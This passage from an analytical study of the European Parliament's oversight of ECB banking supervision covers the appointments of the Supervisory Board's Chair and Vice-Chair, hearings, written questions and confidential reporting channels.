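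The dispute over the record of the Supervisory Board's discussions is the best evidence of how principle and bargaining combined. In the leaked paper, the ECB offered Parliament summaries of those discussions, so it had already accepted that Parliament should learn something about them. Principled arguments had led the ECB to accept this, but they could not settle whether Parliament should get a summary, a meaningful record or detailed minutes. The ECB changed its position on that question when Parliament held back its vote.

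Parliament had that vote only because the EBA's voting rules needed changing, which had nothing to do with the ECB's accountability. If those rules had not needed changing, Parliament would have had to rely on persuasion. The ECB would still have been more accountable to Parliament for supervision than for monetary policy, but the difference would probably have been smaller.

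## Choosing and removing the heads of supervision

The ECB picks the candidates for Chair and Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board, but none can be appointed without the European Parliament's approval. Parliament therefore has more power than if it were only consulted, because others could then ignore its opinion, but less than if it chose the candidates itself.

Parliament has voted on Yves Mersch, a central banker from Luxembourg, under both rules. In October 2012 MEPs voted by 325 to 300 against putting him on the ECB's Executive Board. They thought him well qualified but were angry that governments had ignored their request to consider at least one woman. Their vote could not stop the appointment (ForexLive, 2012), and Mersch joined the Executive Board. In 2019 the ECB proposed him as Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board, and this time a refusal would have been binding. Parliament approved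 him by 379 votes to 230, according to the European Parliament's *European Central Bank (ECB)* (2019).

### From the vacancy notice to the appointment

Part II of the 2013 agreement between the European Parliament and the European Central Bank sets out the steps for selecting a Chair. The ECB first sets the criteria, which include knowledge of banks and markets and experience of financial supervision. It must give ECON the criteria and job profile two weeks before the Governing Council publishes the vacancy. ECON cannot change them, but its members can object before anyone has applied.

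Once the applications are in, the ECB tells ECON how many people applied, their mix of skills, genders and nationalities, and how it will screen them. It then draws up a shortlist of at least two people, which it must send to ECON at least three weeks before proposing a candidate. ECON has one week to ask questions about the criteria and the shortlist, and the ECB has two weeks to answer. If both sides use all their time and the ECB waits only the minimum three weeks, the answers can arrive on the same day as the proposal, too late to influence it.

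The Governing Council chooses a candidate for Chair after hearing the Supervisory Board. Under Article 26 of the SSM Regulation, the candidate must have recognised standing and experience in banking and finance and must not be a member of the Governing Council. The ECB sends Parliament the candidate's name with written reasons. Parliament's ECON committee questions the candidate at a public hearing and votes. The full Parliament then votes, normally within six weeks of the proposal. If Parliament approves, the Council of the EU appoints the Chair by a qualified majority of the countries in the SSM. The term is five years and cannot be renewed.

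If Parliament rejects the ECB's candidate, the ECB can return to the original applicants or start again with a new vacancy notice. It does not have to propose the other person on the shortlist, so MEPs cannot be sure of getting the candidate they want by rejecting a rival.

Choosing a Vice-Chair is simpler because the ECB must propose a member of its own Executive Board. The candidate still needs a public hearing, Parliament's approval and a Council decision, but the agreement does not require an open competition or a shortlist.

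The ECB proposed the first Chair, Danièle Nouy of France, on 22 November 2013, and Parliament approved her less than three weeks later, on 11 December, according to the Council of the European Union's (2013) decision appointing her. ECON had held its hearing on 27 November. Parliament's vote was 555 to 50 (European Parliament, *European Central Bank*, 2013).

### Private interviews before the ECB chooses

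ECON has since gained some influence that the agreement does not provide for. It interviews the shortlisted candidates in private before the Governing Council chooses. In October 2018 the candidates were Sharon Donnery, deputy governor of Ireland's central bank; Andrea Enria, the Italian head of the EBA; and Robert Ophèle, head of France's markets regulator. The committee found Donnery and Enria acceptable and rejected Ophèle, according to Bloomberg's *ECB Buries Its Diversity Agenda Giving Middle-Aged Man Key Post*. The Irish Times' *Sharon Donnery in last two for top ECB job* reported that MEPs did not express a preference between the remaining two.

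The Governing Council chose Enria by secret ballot. ECON approved him by 42 votes to 1 (Agence Europe, *Green light from MEPs for appointment of Mr Enria*), and the full Parliament approved him by 467 to 47, with 106 abstentions (European Parliament, *European Central Bank*, 2018).

Before the interviews, The Irish Times' *Ireland’s frontrunner for EU bank watchdog job faces parliament grilling* reported that ECB insiders were usually reluctant to go against Parliament because of its veto. The 2018 outcome fits that account but is weak evidence for it. Ophèle might have lost even without ECON's rejection, since Donnery was the favourite and reportedly had Mario Draghi's private backing. The Governing Council also did not have to overrule MEPs to choose Enria, because they had accepted him too.

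### The choice of Claudia Buch

The 2023 appointment was a better test because MEPs had a favourite and the ECB chose someone else. On 5 July the ECB shortlisted Claudia Buch, Vice-President of Germany's Bundesbank, and Margarita Delgado, deputy governor of the Bank of Spain. The Governing Council proposed Buch on 13 September. ECON heard and approved her on 20 September, by 29 votes to 23 with 2 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for the appointment of the Chair* (2023).

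The full Parliament approved Buch on 3 October by 357 votes to 195, with 42 abstentions (European Parliament, *European Central Bank*, 2023). The Council appointed her on 19 October for a term beginning on 1 January 2024 (Bundesbank, *Claudia Buch appointed Chair of the ECB’s Supervisory Board*, 2023).

Reports that MEPs had preferred Delgado are well founded. Canepa and Koranyi (2023) wrote in *ECB's supervisor pick gets Brussels' backing after tough hearing* that Parliament had preferred her because she had more experience as a supervisor. In an earlier report for Reuters, they cited two people at the private interviews in July who said Delgado came out ahead. One of the two said Buch also made a good impression but went into less detail on supervision. The ECB (2023) confirmed that the Governing Council had received the views of ECON's coordinators, who each lead one political group's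 members on the committee.

The liberal Renew Europe group, which supported Buch, openly confirmed the preference. Its statement, *Vote on ECB's supervisory board* (Cuena Vilches, 2023), said that ECON had initially opted for Delgado and that the ECB had not followed the committee's position. That wording makes the preference sound more formal than it was. The coordinators conducted the interviews and, according to the Reuters sources, took no vote. EUobserver's *MEPs back Germany's Buch to lead ECB supervisory arm* (2023) called their recommendation unanimous, which is possible if they agreed without voting. Neither the whole committee nor the whole Parliament had voted for Delgado.

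At the public hearing, most MEPs who spoke criticised the ECB for disregarding their opinion. Some also doubted Buch's experience. She had been responsible for financial stability at the Bundesbank for a decade but had represented Germany on the Supervisory Board only since March, Reuters' *Germany's Buch picked for top ECB supervision role* noted.

Jonás Fernández, a Spanish Socialist, raised a legal objection to Buch's candidacy. She was the alternate, or stand-in, for the Bundesbank's President on the Governing Council, and the Regulation bars members of the Council from becoming Chair. The ECB replied in a legal opinion that an alternate is not a member. The wording of Article 26 supports the ECB, since it mentions only members. Fernández's objection has some merit if the rule is meant to keep monetary policy and supervision apart, but Buch largely addressed it by promising to resign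 as alternate if appointed.

National politics also came into the dispute. Some people thought choosing a German would help Spain's finance minister, Nadia Calviño, become president of the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, according to Agence Europe's *Claudia Buch says she has skills and experience* (2023). Renew insisted that the vote should not be used to bargain for other posts.

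Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, Renew's coordinator, explained the group's vote by saying that Buch was very competent and that a refusal would have caused an institutional crisis and encouraged Eurosceptics. Other MEPs who were unhappy with the ECB but did not reject Buch probably had the same reasons. Enria's term was also due to end in December, so a refusal would have left the ECB about three months to find a successor. The ECB could have chosen Delgado instead but was not required to.

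The veto thus allows Parliament to exclude a candidate it considers unfit, but it gives MEPs much less influence over the choice between two people they can accept. The Governing Council could reasonably expect that MEPs would not start a crisis over a good candidate just because they preferred another. It still took some risk, because a majority in ECON would have opposed Buch if four members had switched from yes to no, although her margin in the full Parliament was much safer. Proposing her would have been far riskier if the coordinators had told the ECB that she was unacceptable, as ECON did with Ophèle.

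Yon-Courtin warned that ECON "has used its veto power before" and would do so again. Parliament has approved every candidate the ECB has proposed for Chair or Vice-Chair, so the nearest precedent for these posts is the private rejection of Ophèle. That record alone does not show that the veto is weak, since the ECB may avoid proposing people Parliament would reject. The 2023 selection is stronger evidence of weakness, because the ECB knew which candidate the coordinators preferred and could still choose the other. Renew said afterwards that the coordinators were looking for ways to protect Parliament's role in future.

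### Gender balance and the Vice-Chairs

Under the Regulation, appointments to the Supervisory Board must respect gender balance, experience and qualification. Parliament has often complained that the ECB and governments neglect gender balance, but its own part in Enria's appointment was awkward. After the interviews, ECON's chairman, Roberto Gualtieri, summarised MEPs' views in a confidential letter to Draghi. The letter highlighted that Donnery was a woman and that Enria had experience, according to Bloomberg's *Top ECB Candidate Gets Points for Gender Before Experience*. This gave the ECB an easy justification for choosing Enria over Donnery.

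The main obstacle for the Vice-Chair is that the ECB must choose from the members of its Executive Board, whom governments appoint. Parliament approved the first Vice-Chair, Sabine Lautenschläger, in February 2014 by 521 votes to 57 (Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's procedures). When the ECB came to replace her in 2019, she was the only woman on the Executive Board. Her successor therefore had to be a man, as BloombergQuint's *Mersch Faces Months of Limbo After ECB Supervision Nomination* observed.

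In 2020 some MEPs tried to use their veto over the Vice-Chair to influence the governments' choice of a replacement for Mersch on the Executive Board. Both candidates were men. Socialist, Liberal and Green MEPs threatened to veto a later appointment to the Supervisory Board, according to Vulcan Consulting's *European Parliament criticises ECB Executive Board selection process*. In November ECON backed one of the two candidates, Frank Elderson of the Netherlands, by only 33 votes to 21. Giegold (2020), the Green MEP who had helped to delay the 2013 vote, reported that the Greens, Socialists and Left had said they would vote against Elderson because there were no women candidates.

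The threat came to nothing, and in January 2021 ECON approved Elderson as Vice-Chair by 46 votes to 6. Giegold (2021) listed the Greens and Socialists among the groups in favour. The full Parliament approved him in February by 572 votes to 71, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives go-ahead for appointment of Frank Elderson* (2021). Elderson was already on the Executive Board by then, and rejecting him as Vice-Chair would not have removed him from it. It would also have punished the ECB for a list of candidates that governments had drawn up.

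Elderson's reappointment is the most recent use of the procedure. The ECB asked Parliament on 17 December 2025 to approve a second term for him, and ECON held a hearing on 28 January 2026. The committee approved him the next day by 35 votes to 11, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs give green light to reappointment of Frank Elderson* (2026). The full Parliament approved him on 10 February by 434 votes to 169, with 44 abstentions (European Parliament, *European Central Bank*, 2026). Its decision, *Appointment of the Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board* (2026), repeats its commitment to gender balance but approves him without conditions.

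When a Vice-Chair is proposed for a second term, MEPs can vote on someone who has already done the job. They never can with a Chair, who can serve only once. Opposition to Elderson was larger in 2026 than in 2021, but European elections had changed Parliament's membership in between, so the increase may have little to do with his record.

His extended term runs until 14 December 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB welcomes extension of key supervisory official's term* (2026). Buch's five-year term ends about two weeks later. If both serve their full terms, Parliament will probably have to vote on the two posts within a few months of each other, and could judge the candidates as a pair.

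### Removing a Chair

Parliament has much less control over whether a Chair stays in office. Article 26(4) of the Regulation allows removal only if the Chair no longer fulfils the conditions required for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. Only the ECB can propose removal, and it must explain its proposal to Parliament. ECON votes on a draft resolution, and the full Parliament then votes on whether to approve the proposal. If Parliament approves, the Council may remove the Chair by a qualified majority of the countries in the SSM. Any of the three institutions can therefore stop a removal.

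Parliament or the Council can tell the ECB that it believes the grounds for removal exist. The ECB must reply in writing within four weeks, but if it disagrees, Article 26(4) provides no further step. When the 2013 deal was struck, Greens/EFA's *Deal on democratic scrutiny could clear way for banking supervision system* said that Parliament "can initiate the dismissal" of the Chair. That overstates the power, since Parliament can ask for a removal but cannot initiate one.

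A Vice-Chair is even harder to remove, because the Court of Justice must first retire that person from the Executive Board. The ECB can then propose removal from the Supervisory Board, and this again needs Parliament's approval and a Council decision.

Suppose a hard-working Chair believes that banks can safely lend more against office buildings without extra capital. A large majority of MEPs think this is reckless. The Chair has taken no bribes and hidden nothing, so there is no serious misconduct. MEPs might argue that this poor judgement makes the Chair unfit for the job. Maricut-Akbik lists "poor performance" as a ground for removal, which would support this argument, but Article 26(4) does not contain the phrase.

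The article does not define the conditions a Chair must continue to fulfil. Being too ill to work would presumably count, as would taking a post at a national supervisor, which the Regulation forbids. If an unpopular policy also counted, MEPs could threaten to dismiss a Chair who did not do as they wished, which would be hard to reconcile with the ban on instructions. The ECB would also have to propose removing its own Chair over decisions that the Supervisory Board had backed and the Governing Council had allowed, so the Chair would almost certainly stay.

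A Chair who ignored repeated staff warnings before a bank failed would be a harder case. Serious enough neglect might amount to misconduct, but the ECB would still have to agree before Parliament could vote. Nouy and Enria each completed their five years, so neither appointment tested how serious the neglect would have to be.

The drawback of this protection is that a Chair who is honest but wrong can remain in office for years. The rules give Parliament most of its influence at the start of the term, when MEPs know least about how the Chair will act.

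### Members whom Parliament does not approve

Parliament votes on only two of the Supervisory Board's more than two dozen members. The Governing Council appoints the other ECB representatives, who must not have duties directly related to monetary policy. National members hold most of the votes, so members who never had to appear before ECON for approval could outvote even a Chair whom Parliament approved unanimously.

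## Reports, hearings and written questions

Once a Chair is in office, MEPs have little influence over who runs supervision, but they can ask the Chair to explain it in public through an annual report, hearings and written questions. The monetary track has all three, but only the supervisory track has binding rules that require the ECB to attend hearings and answer letters.

### What the ECB has to explain

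Under the 2013 agreement, the ECB must describe in its annual report how it carried out its supervisory tasks, shared them with national supervisors and worked with other authorities. It must also explain how it kept supervision separate from monetary policy. Finally, it must report on its staff (including the number and nationality of experts on loan from national authorities), its code of conduct, its budget, the fees it charges banks and its experience with tip-offs about breaches of the rules.

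This shows readers how the ECB organises supervision and what it costs. They will find it harder to tell whether supervision works, because nothing on the list requires the ECB to set a goal for the year and report whether it met it.

The Chair presents the report to ECON at a public hearing. The committee receives a confidential draft four working days earlier, which leaves members little time to prepare questions. The finished report also goes to the Council, the Commission, the Eurogroup and the national parliaments of the SSM countries, according to *Accountability*, an overview on ECB Banking Supervision's website.

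ECON and the ECB agree on dates for two ordinary hearings a year, and the committee can invite the Chair to extra exchanges as issues arise. With the session on the annual report, there are usually three hearings a year, each lasting 90 to 120 minutes. The Chair makes a statement, then MEPs ask questions, with larger political groups getting more speaking time. Maricut-Akbik counted an average of 28 questions per session, so even a 120-minute hearing leaves little more than four minutes for each question and its answer.

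MEPs can also send written questions through ECON's Chair to the Chair of the Supervisory Board, who must reply within five weeks. Parliament and the ECB both publish the exchange. Neither the Regulation nor the agreement defines a good answer. The ECB can meet its obligation by explaining a decision in detail or by writing politely that it cannot discuss the matter, and finding out which kind of reply MEPs usually get requires reading the letters.

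### What MEPs asked between 2013 and 2018

*Holding the Supervisor to Account* (Maricut-Akbik, 2018) covers 283 letters and 13 public hearings from October 2013 to April 2018. Maricut-Akbik later developed the study into a book chapter.

The study's 283 letters include those sent by MEPs and those sent by the ECB. MEPs wrote 150 of them. The ECB wrote 123 replies, often answering several letters from the same person at once, and seven letters that followed up on hearings. The remaining three documents contain both questions and answers, and date from before the first Chair took office. MEPs' letters contained 337 separate questions and the hearings another 369, so the study covers 706 questions and as many answers.

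Maricut-Akbik sorted the questions by hand according to what MEPs wanted from the ECB. She classed as "weak" oversight any request for information, such as how many banks the ECB inspected last year, or for a justification, such as why it approved a merger. Requests to change a decision or punish whoever was responsible counted as "strong" oversight. She did not count as oversight any request for the ECB's views on policy, typically on a banking law that Parliament was negotiating, because these concerned future rules rather than the ECB's past actions.

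The numbers in her charts add up as follows, with shares calculated from all 706 questions:

| What MEPs asked for | Letters | Hearings | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 161 | 135 | 296 | 42% |
| Justification | 107 | 109 | 216 | 31% |
| Change of decision or conduct | 29 | 44 | 73 | 10% |
| Sanctions | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% |
| Views on policy | 30 | 81 | 111 | 16% |

Maricut-Akbik gives higher shares for information (49.7 per cent) and justification (36.3 per cent) because she excludes policy questions. On that basis, 86 per cent of oversight questions were weak.

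Policy questions made up more than a fifth of those asked at hearings. Maricut-Akbik considers them wasted, since the EU formally consults the ECB on such laws anyway. An ECB official who commented on her draft disagreed, saying that both institutions benefit from exchanging views on legislation. The official has a point about the value of the advice, but a hearing has room for only a few dozen questions. MEPs can get policy advice on other occasions, but they have few other chances to question the Chair in public about what the ECB has done.

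Hearings and letters also attracted different MEPs. The two largest groups, the centre-right European People's Party and the Socialists and Democrats, each accounted for 29 per cent of the MEPs who spoke at hearings. Among those who signed letters, the Left group came first with 24 per cent and the Greens second with 17 per cent. Both were small groups with little speaking time, which they could make up for by writing letters.

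MEPs asked most often, by far, about the situation of particular banks, usually ones that had done badly in stress tests or were about to fail. This subject came up in 278 questions, including more than half of those in letters. MEPs were also least likely to get a full answer on it, because professional secrecy covers most of what the ECB knows about a named bank.

### Why she calls the oversight weak

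"Weak" refers to the kind of demand a question makes, not its quality. A sharp question about why the ECB let a reckless bank keep its licence would count as weak, while a vague demand for better supervision would count as strong.

Maricut-Akbik attributes the pattern mostly to law. The ECB may not take instructions, Parliament cannot impose sanctions on it, and secrecy keeps MEPs from seeing the decisions they would most like to challenge. She also gives a political reason: national opposition parties have an interest in exposing the government's mistakes, but no party in the European Parliament opposes the ECB in that way. MEPs from many groups and countries therefore each pursue their own concerns and seldom coordinate.

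Her label therefore reflects the law at least as much as the MEPs. Members who understand that they cannot give the ECB orders will naturally ask for reasons instead, and the rules were meant to produce a high share of such questions. Whether the ECB gave its reasons matters more than how often MEPs asked for them.

The ECB replied explicitly to 429 of the 706 questions. Another 204 got an intermediate reply, such as a partial answer or a referral to another authority, and 73 got no real reply. If policy questions are excluded, the ECB replied explicitly to 56 per cent of the remaining oversight questions. Maricut-Akbik puts this figure at 47 per cent because she removes policy questions from the explicit replies but still divides by all 706 questions.

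The ECB also replied explicitly to 70 per cent of requests to justify its decisions, but to only 48 per cent of requests for information. Secrecy probably explains much of the gap, because a supervisor can often defend a decision in general terms but cannot answer a request for a particular bank's figures that way.

Some answers were missing for reasons other than refusal. In 49 cases the Chair spoke in generalities or ran out of time, often after spending too long on an earlier question from the same MEP. In another 95, the ECB said the matter was outside its powers, which was often true. The ECB does not handle consumer complaints or prosecute money laundering, and other EU bodies design stress tests and wind up banks that fail.

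Such answers can still leave an MEP with no one who can fully explain what happened. Banif, a small Portuguese bank, failed in December 2015. The following year Nuno Melo, a Portuguese MEP, sent the ECB 12 letters about its role in the failure. The Chair, Danièle Nouy, repeatedly told him to ask Banco de Portugal, the national supervisor responsible for small banks there. But the ECB had also approved a limit on Banif's access to central bank loans shortly before the failure, and Vice-President Vítor Constâncio, one of the ECB officials who oversaw those loans, had once run Banco de Portugal. The ECB's President answers for central bank lending, which belongs to the monetary track. Responsibility for explaining the failure was therefore split between the Chair, the President and Banco de Portugal.

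The European Commission has suspected the ECB of using this argument too freely. In its first review of the SSM, in 2017, the Commission mildly criticised the ECB for blaming the EBA for flaws in the stress tests, even though the ECB shared responsibility for their quality.

MEPs did change the ECB's conduct once. In October 2017 the ECB published draft guidance on how much money banks should set aside against new loans that borrowers stop repaying. Members of ECON thought the ECB was adding to the law instead of applying it, and they asked Parliament's lawyers for an opinion before the hearing in November. At the hearing, Nouy conceded that some of the wording was unclear. The ECB then revised a clause that seemed to require banks to prove they had set aside enough, and postponed the starting date from 1 January to 1 April 2018. Maricut-Akbik found 24 answers in which the ECB was willing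 to change course, and all of them concerned this document.

MEPs from several groups had pressed the same point, backed by legal advice, and Nouy could discuss the guidance freely because it was a general policy. MEPs may not deserve all the credit, since the ECB had also consulted the public on the draft and banks had their own reasons to object.

Maricut-Akbik recommends that ECON hold more hearings like that one. The committee could take one topic at a time, divide the work within political groups and discuss new laws at other times. She also asks Parliament to publish transcripts of the Chair's hearings, as it already did on the monetary track for the Monetary Dialogue.

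Even with better organised questions, MEPs would still lack a standard for judging the answers. In *Towards a Meaningful Prudential Supervision Dialogue in the Euro Area?*, Amtenbrink and Markakis (2017) worked out what an overseer needs to hold a supervisor to account, then assessed Parliament's powers and the early practice of the hearings. According to Maricut-Akbik, they noted that MEPs have no clear yardstick for whether the ECB is fulfilling its supervisory mandate.

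Maricut-Akbik proposes that the ECB publish benchmarks for each of its aims: safe banks, financial integration and consistent supervision across countries. The benchmarks need not be numbers, and the ECB could revise them. This would give MEPs something to ask about other than individual banks, which the ECB can seldom discuss. But a supervisor that writes its own benchmarks can choose easy ones, so ECON would need to question the choice of benchmarks as well as the results.

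### From a newspaper report to a published answer

A question about Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank, shows how the process works when an MEP starts with solid information. In the summer of 2016, European authorities ran a stress test, which estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. Deutsche Bank had arranged to sell its stake in Hua Xia, a Chinese bank, but the sale was not due to close until the end of the year. The ECB let Deutsche Bank count the sale anyway, which improved its result.

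The Financial Times reported this on 10 October. MEPs then wrote the ECB nine letters to ask why it had made an exception to its rules, and some of them copied sentences from the article. Nouy gave two reasons in her published answer. The ECB had regarded the completion of the sale as a formality, and the sale did close by the end of the year. Deutsche Bank had also formally asked for the exception, while other banks that MEPs thought were in a similar position had not. The ECB replied to all nine letters with almost the same text.

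MEPs learned from the answer what the ECB had decided and why, and they could check for themselves whether the sale had gone through. The answer was much more informative than a letter Nouy sent to another MEP in 2016, in which she wrote that the ECB "cannot comment on the interactions with individual supervised institutions".

It was less convincing on whether the ECB had treated banks equally. The sale closed in December, but that does not prove it was a formality in July. That other banks did not ask for an exception means little unless they knew they could have one. Many MEPs were not satisfied either and returned to the subject at the November hearing.

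MEPs could press the ECB because journalists had already found the essential facts. Maricut-Akbik concludes that MEPs are eager to challenge supervisory decisions but have the necessary background in only a few cases. Written questions are therefore better at making the ECB respond to a known problem than at uncovering new ones.

### Fewer letters after 2019

The ECB's own figures for the next full parliamentary term appear in a section on supervision in the article by Dreher and colleagues. Between 2019 and 2024, the Chair received 51 letters from MEPs and attended 15 public hearings. (The article's yearly breakdown of hearings adds up to 16, so one session may have been counted differently.)

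The 51 letters should be compared with the 150 that MEPs sent in the earlier period, not with the total of 283. That is still a steep fall, from about 33 letters a year to about ten. MEPs sent 52 letters in 2017 alone, more than in the whole of the later term.

ECB staff used a large language model to sort the questions by topic. At hearings, 33 per cent of questions were about EU policy and the banking union, 28 per cent about risks to financial stability and 21 per cent about supervisory practices. Questions in letters were more often about particular decisions. Of these, 43 per cent were about supervisory decisions the ECB had already taken, 24 per cent about risks to the financial sector and the ECB's approach to them, and 17 per cent about specific cases involving individual banks.

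The last figure does not show that MEPs had lost interest in individual banks, which had featured in more than half of the questions in earlier letters, because the categories differ. Maricut-Akbik's study would count a question about a past decision on a named bank under individual banks, but the ECB's model could have placed it among past decisions. Like the ECB's count for the monetary hearings, this one sorts questions only by subject, so it cannot be compared with her shares of weak and strong questions. The article gives no error rate for the model's sorting of these questions.

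The most likely reason for the fall in letters is that fewer euro area banks were in trouble. Fromage's point that MEPs ask less when there is no banking crisis fits the earlier figures well. MEPs sent only 12 letters in 2014 and 22 in 2015, even though the SSM was new and they might have been most curious about it then. The number jumped to 50 in 2016, after Banif's failure and during the dispute over Deutsche Bank, and stayed high in 2017, when Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, failed.

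The later term also had upheavals, including the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse in 2023. But the ECB had not supervised either group, as one was American and the other Swiss. MEPs had general worries about the safety of euro area banks, which they could raise at a hearing. In March 2023 ECON held an extra hearing with the heads of the Supervisory Board and the EBA.

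Letters to the ECB's President about monetary policy also declined after their peak in 2015 and 2016, which again suggests that MEPs write in response to events. A few persistent correspondents cannot explain the decline in letters about supervision, because Melo's 12 letters and the nine on Deutsche Bank made up only 14 per cent of the earlier total. Without them, MEPs would still have sent about 28 a year.

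MEPs may also have stopped writing because they had learned what kind of answer to expect. Maricut-Akbik observed that some of them asked about the same bank several times and then gave up, knowing that they could not force the ECB to reply. Discouragement and a lack of failing banks would both reduce letters about individual banks, so the totals cannot show which was responsible. The failure of a large euro area bank would be a better test. If MEPs then wrote as often as they did in 2016, discouragement was probably not the main reason for the decline.

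### Recent hearings

The usual pattern has continued under Claudia Buch, who appeared before ECON on 27 March, 15 July and 5 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) cites all three hearings in its yearly resolution on the banking union. ECB Banking Supervision has since replied in writing in its *Feedback on the European Parliament’s resolution on Banking Union*.

Parliament's staff try to narrow the gap in expertise by preparing MEPs for these sessions. For one hearing with Buch, Rokos Castillo, Sabol and Spitzer wrote a 12-page briefing on subjects including capital requirements, climate risk and the Italian bank UniCredit's stake in Germany's Commerzbank. Such briefings make MEPs less dependent on newspapers, but the staff who write them have no more access to confidential supervisory files than any other outsider.

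The European Parliament's *Banking Union* (2025), updated in December 2025, covers the hearings held since July 2024 with Buch and with the head of the Single Resolution Board. It also lists the briefings and outside research that ECON requested, and sets out the legal basis for the hearings. It is a useful record of what took place, but it cannot show whether MEPs learned much from the hearings.

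For the tenth anniversary of the SSM, ECON commissioned three studies from outside experts. *Looking back at 10 years of parliamentary scrutiny in the Banking Union* (Sabol and Sangers, 2024) summarises the studies and proposals for stronger accountability. One of the studies, *10 years of parliamentary scrutiny over the Single Supervisory Mechanism* (Resti, 2024), reviews how Parliament had used each channel since 2014 and suggests short-term improvements.

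The most direct comparison of the two tracks is an earlier paper for Parliament. Maricut-Akbik (2022) interviewed MEPs and examined the questions they asked the Chair in public. She found that, despite the 2013 agreement, Parliament's relationship with the ECB was not significantly different in supervision than in monetary policy. Her evidence is mainly about the regular exchanges and less about the veto over appointments, which MEPs use only every few years. Still, her finding gives some reason to doubt that binding rules make hearings tougher. The agreement guarantees that the Chair will attend and reply, as the ECB's President already did by custom, but it cannot improve the questions MEPs ask.

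### National parliaments and finance ministers

Article 21 of the SSM Regulation gives national parliaments their rights. They can comment on the annual report and put questions to the ECB, but the five-week deadline for replies does not apply to them because it comes from an agreement between the ECB and the European Parliament. They can also invite the Chair or another member of the Supervisory Board, together with someone from the national supervisor.

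Having the national supervisor attend is an advantage. Melo's letters about Banif went back and forth over who was responsible, and a committee in Lisbon could have asked both authorities in the same session.

Such visits follow no fixed calendar, and Maricut-Akbik found them too irregular to assess systematically. Much of the scrutiny of national banks seems to happen in the European Parliament instead. Portuguese MEPs made up 23 per cent of those who signed letters to the ECB between 2013 and 2018, more than any other nationality, although Portugal is a fairly small country. They tended to ask about Portugal, as Spanish, Irish and Greek MEPs did about their own countries. The German constitutional court counted the Bundestag's right to question the ECB among the safeguards that make independent supervision acceptable, but a right that a parliament uses only occasionally is a weaker safeguard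 than the court's argument suggests.

The Eurogroup of finance ministers hears the Chair more regularly. Article 20 of the Regulation allows it to call hearings and ask questions, and a 2013 memorandum between the ECB and the Council sets out arrangements similar to those with Parliament. The Chair attends at least twice a year and seems to discuss mostly the same topics as at ECON. ECB Banking Supervision says it publishes its replies to the Eurogroup's written questions, but the discussions are confidential.

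That secrecy strengthens Fromage's objection that an informal body with loose transparency rules is a poor substitute for the Council. Finance ministers are in some ways better placed than MEPs to hold the Chair to account. They have expert staff, their budgets are at risk if a bank fails, and their governments can amend the SSM Regulation if they all agree. But a minister may also want gentle treatment for a large bank at home, and the ECB's independence is meant to protect supervisors from such pressure. When a minister asks the Chair about such a bank in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the minister is checking the supervisor's work or lobbying for the bank.

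## Confidential records and closed meetings

MEPs most often want to know about particular banks, which is what the ECB is least free to discuss in public. The supervisory track therefore includes several channels closed to the public. Dreher and colleagues write that supervision relies on private exchanges more than monetary policy does, because bank data are confidential, supervisors use many different tools, and no single number measures their success.

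There are four levels of access, and the higher levels admit fewer people and restrict more tightly what they may do with the information.

| Level | Who has access | What they get, and when | What they may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public material | Anyone | Annual report, hearings, published letters, a guide to supervisory practices and an explanation of fees; other ECB documents on request, with exceptions | Quote, publish and criticise it |
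| Record of proceedings | ECON | An account of the Supervisory Board's discussions and an annotated list of decisions, every quarter | Use it for oversight, but pass it on only with the ECB's consent |
| Closed exchanges | Representatives of the political groups, or a working group of 15 MEPs | Private talks with the Chair, before hearings and at other times | Draw on them in preparing public questions; the 2013 agreement has no separate rules for them |
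| Special confidential meetings | ECON's Chair and Vice-Chairs, with two staff | Confidential information given orally, after a written request | Reveal nothing to any third person |

### What the record of proceedings leaves out

The record of proceedings was the main point of dispute in the 2013 negotiations, but the agreement that ended them does not specify whether the record is confidential. Published accounts differ. Maricut-Akbik calls it "confidential, annotated records" and, two pages later, a "non-confidential version" that MEPs can read. Amtenbrink and Markakis learned from their inquiries that MEPs have a secure reading room for confidential documents, and they list reports of the SSM's boards among the papers kept there.

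These descriptions are compatible if "confidential" has two meanings. It can mean that a document contains facts the law forbids a supervisor to reveal, or only that access is limited to certain readers. The record is most likely confidential only in the second sense. The ECB removes whatever professional secrecy protects, and MEPs read the rest under restrictions.

The law supports this reading. Under the preamble to the SSM Regulation, all reporting to Parliament is subject to professional secrecy, so the ECB could not send ECON a full account of what the Supervisory Board said about a named bank. It must at least remove anything that would identify the bank. If the Board argued about whether a struggling bank must sell a subsidiary, the record could include the fact that it discussed one bank's recovery plan and the decision that followed. If only one large bank in a country was known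 to be in trouble, the ECB would probably have to leave out the country as well.

Lawmakers made the same limit explicit for another EU supervisory authority. A rule that took effect in January 2020, reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, requires the authority to give Parliament a record of each meeting within six weeks. The record must leave out discussions of individual financial institutions, with a few exceptions.

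The ECB's record can take longer to arrive. Danièle Nouy told ECON that it would come every quarter, according to Central Banking's *ECB reveals plans for supervisory board minutes*. MEPs might read about a January meeting in April. That is soon enough to follow a slow debate, such as one about how banks should treat bad loans, but probably too late when a bank is in an emergency.

MEPs may use the record only for the purpose for which the ECB provided it. The ECB can ask Parliament to keep a list of everyone with access to ECB documents, and Parliament must cooperate with the ECB if someone goes to court to obtain them. An MEP who notices in the record that the Board keeps returning to one subject can ask the Chair about it at a hearing, but cannot quote the record.

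### Private talks with groups of MEPs

The Chair of the Supervisory Board meets privately with ECON's Chair, Vice-Chairs and political group coordinators before public hearings to discuss the agenda. Maricut-Akbik reports that these meetings are much more confrontational than the hearings, with "tough" language that MEPs seldom use in public. She heard this at a closed workshop in October 2018 whose participants cannot be named, so nobody can check it against a transcript. It is plausible, though, because coordinators tend to know the subject well and are not addressing voters in these meetings.

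Parliament also set up a Banking Union Working Group in October 2014. At the time of Amtenbrink and Markakis's study, it had 15 members: ECON's Chair, its four Vice-Chairs, and MEPs from all eight political groups. The group has its own work programme and chooses the topics on which outside experts write briefings for the committee. The Chair of the Supervisory Board attended 12 closed-door meetings with the group's members between 2019 and 2024, two to three a year.

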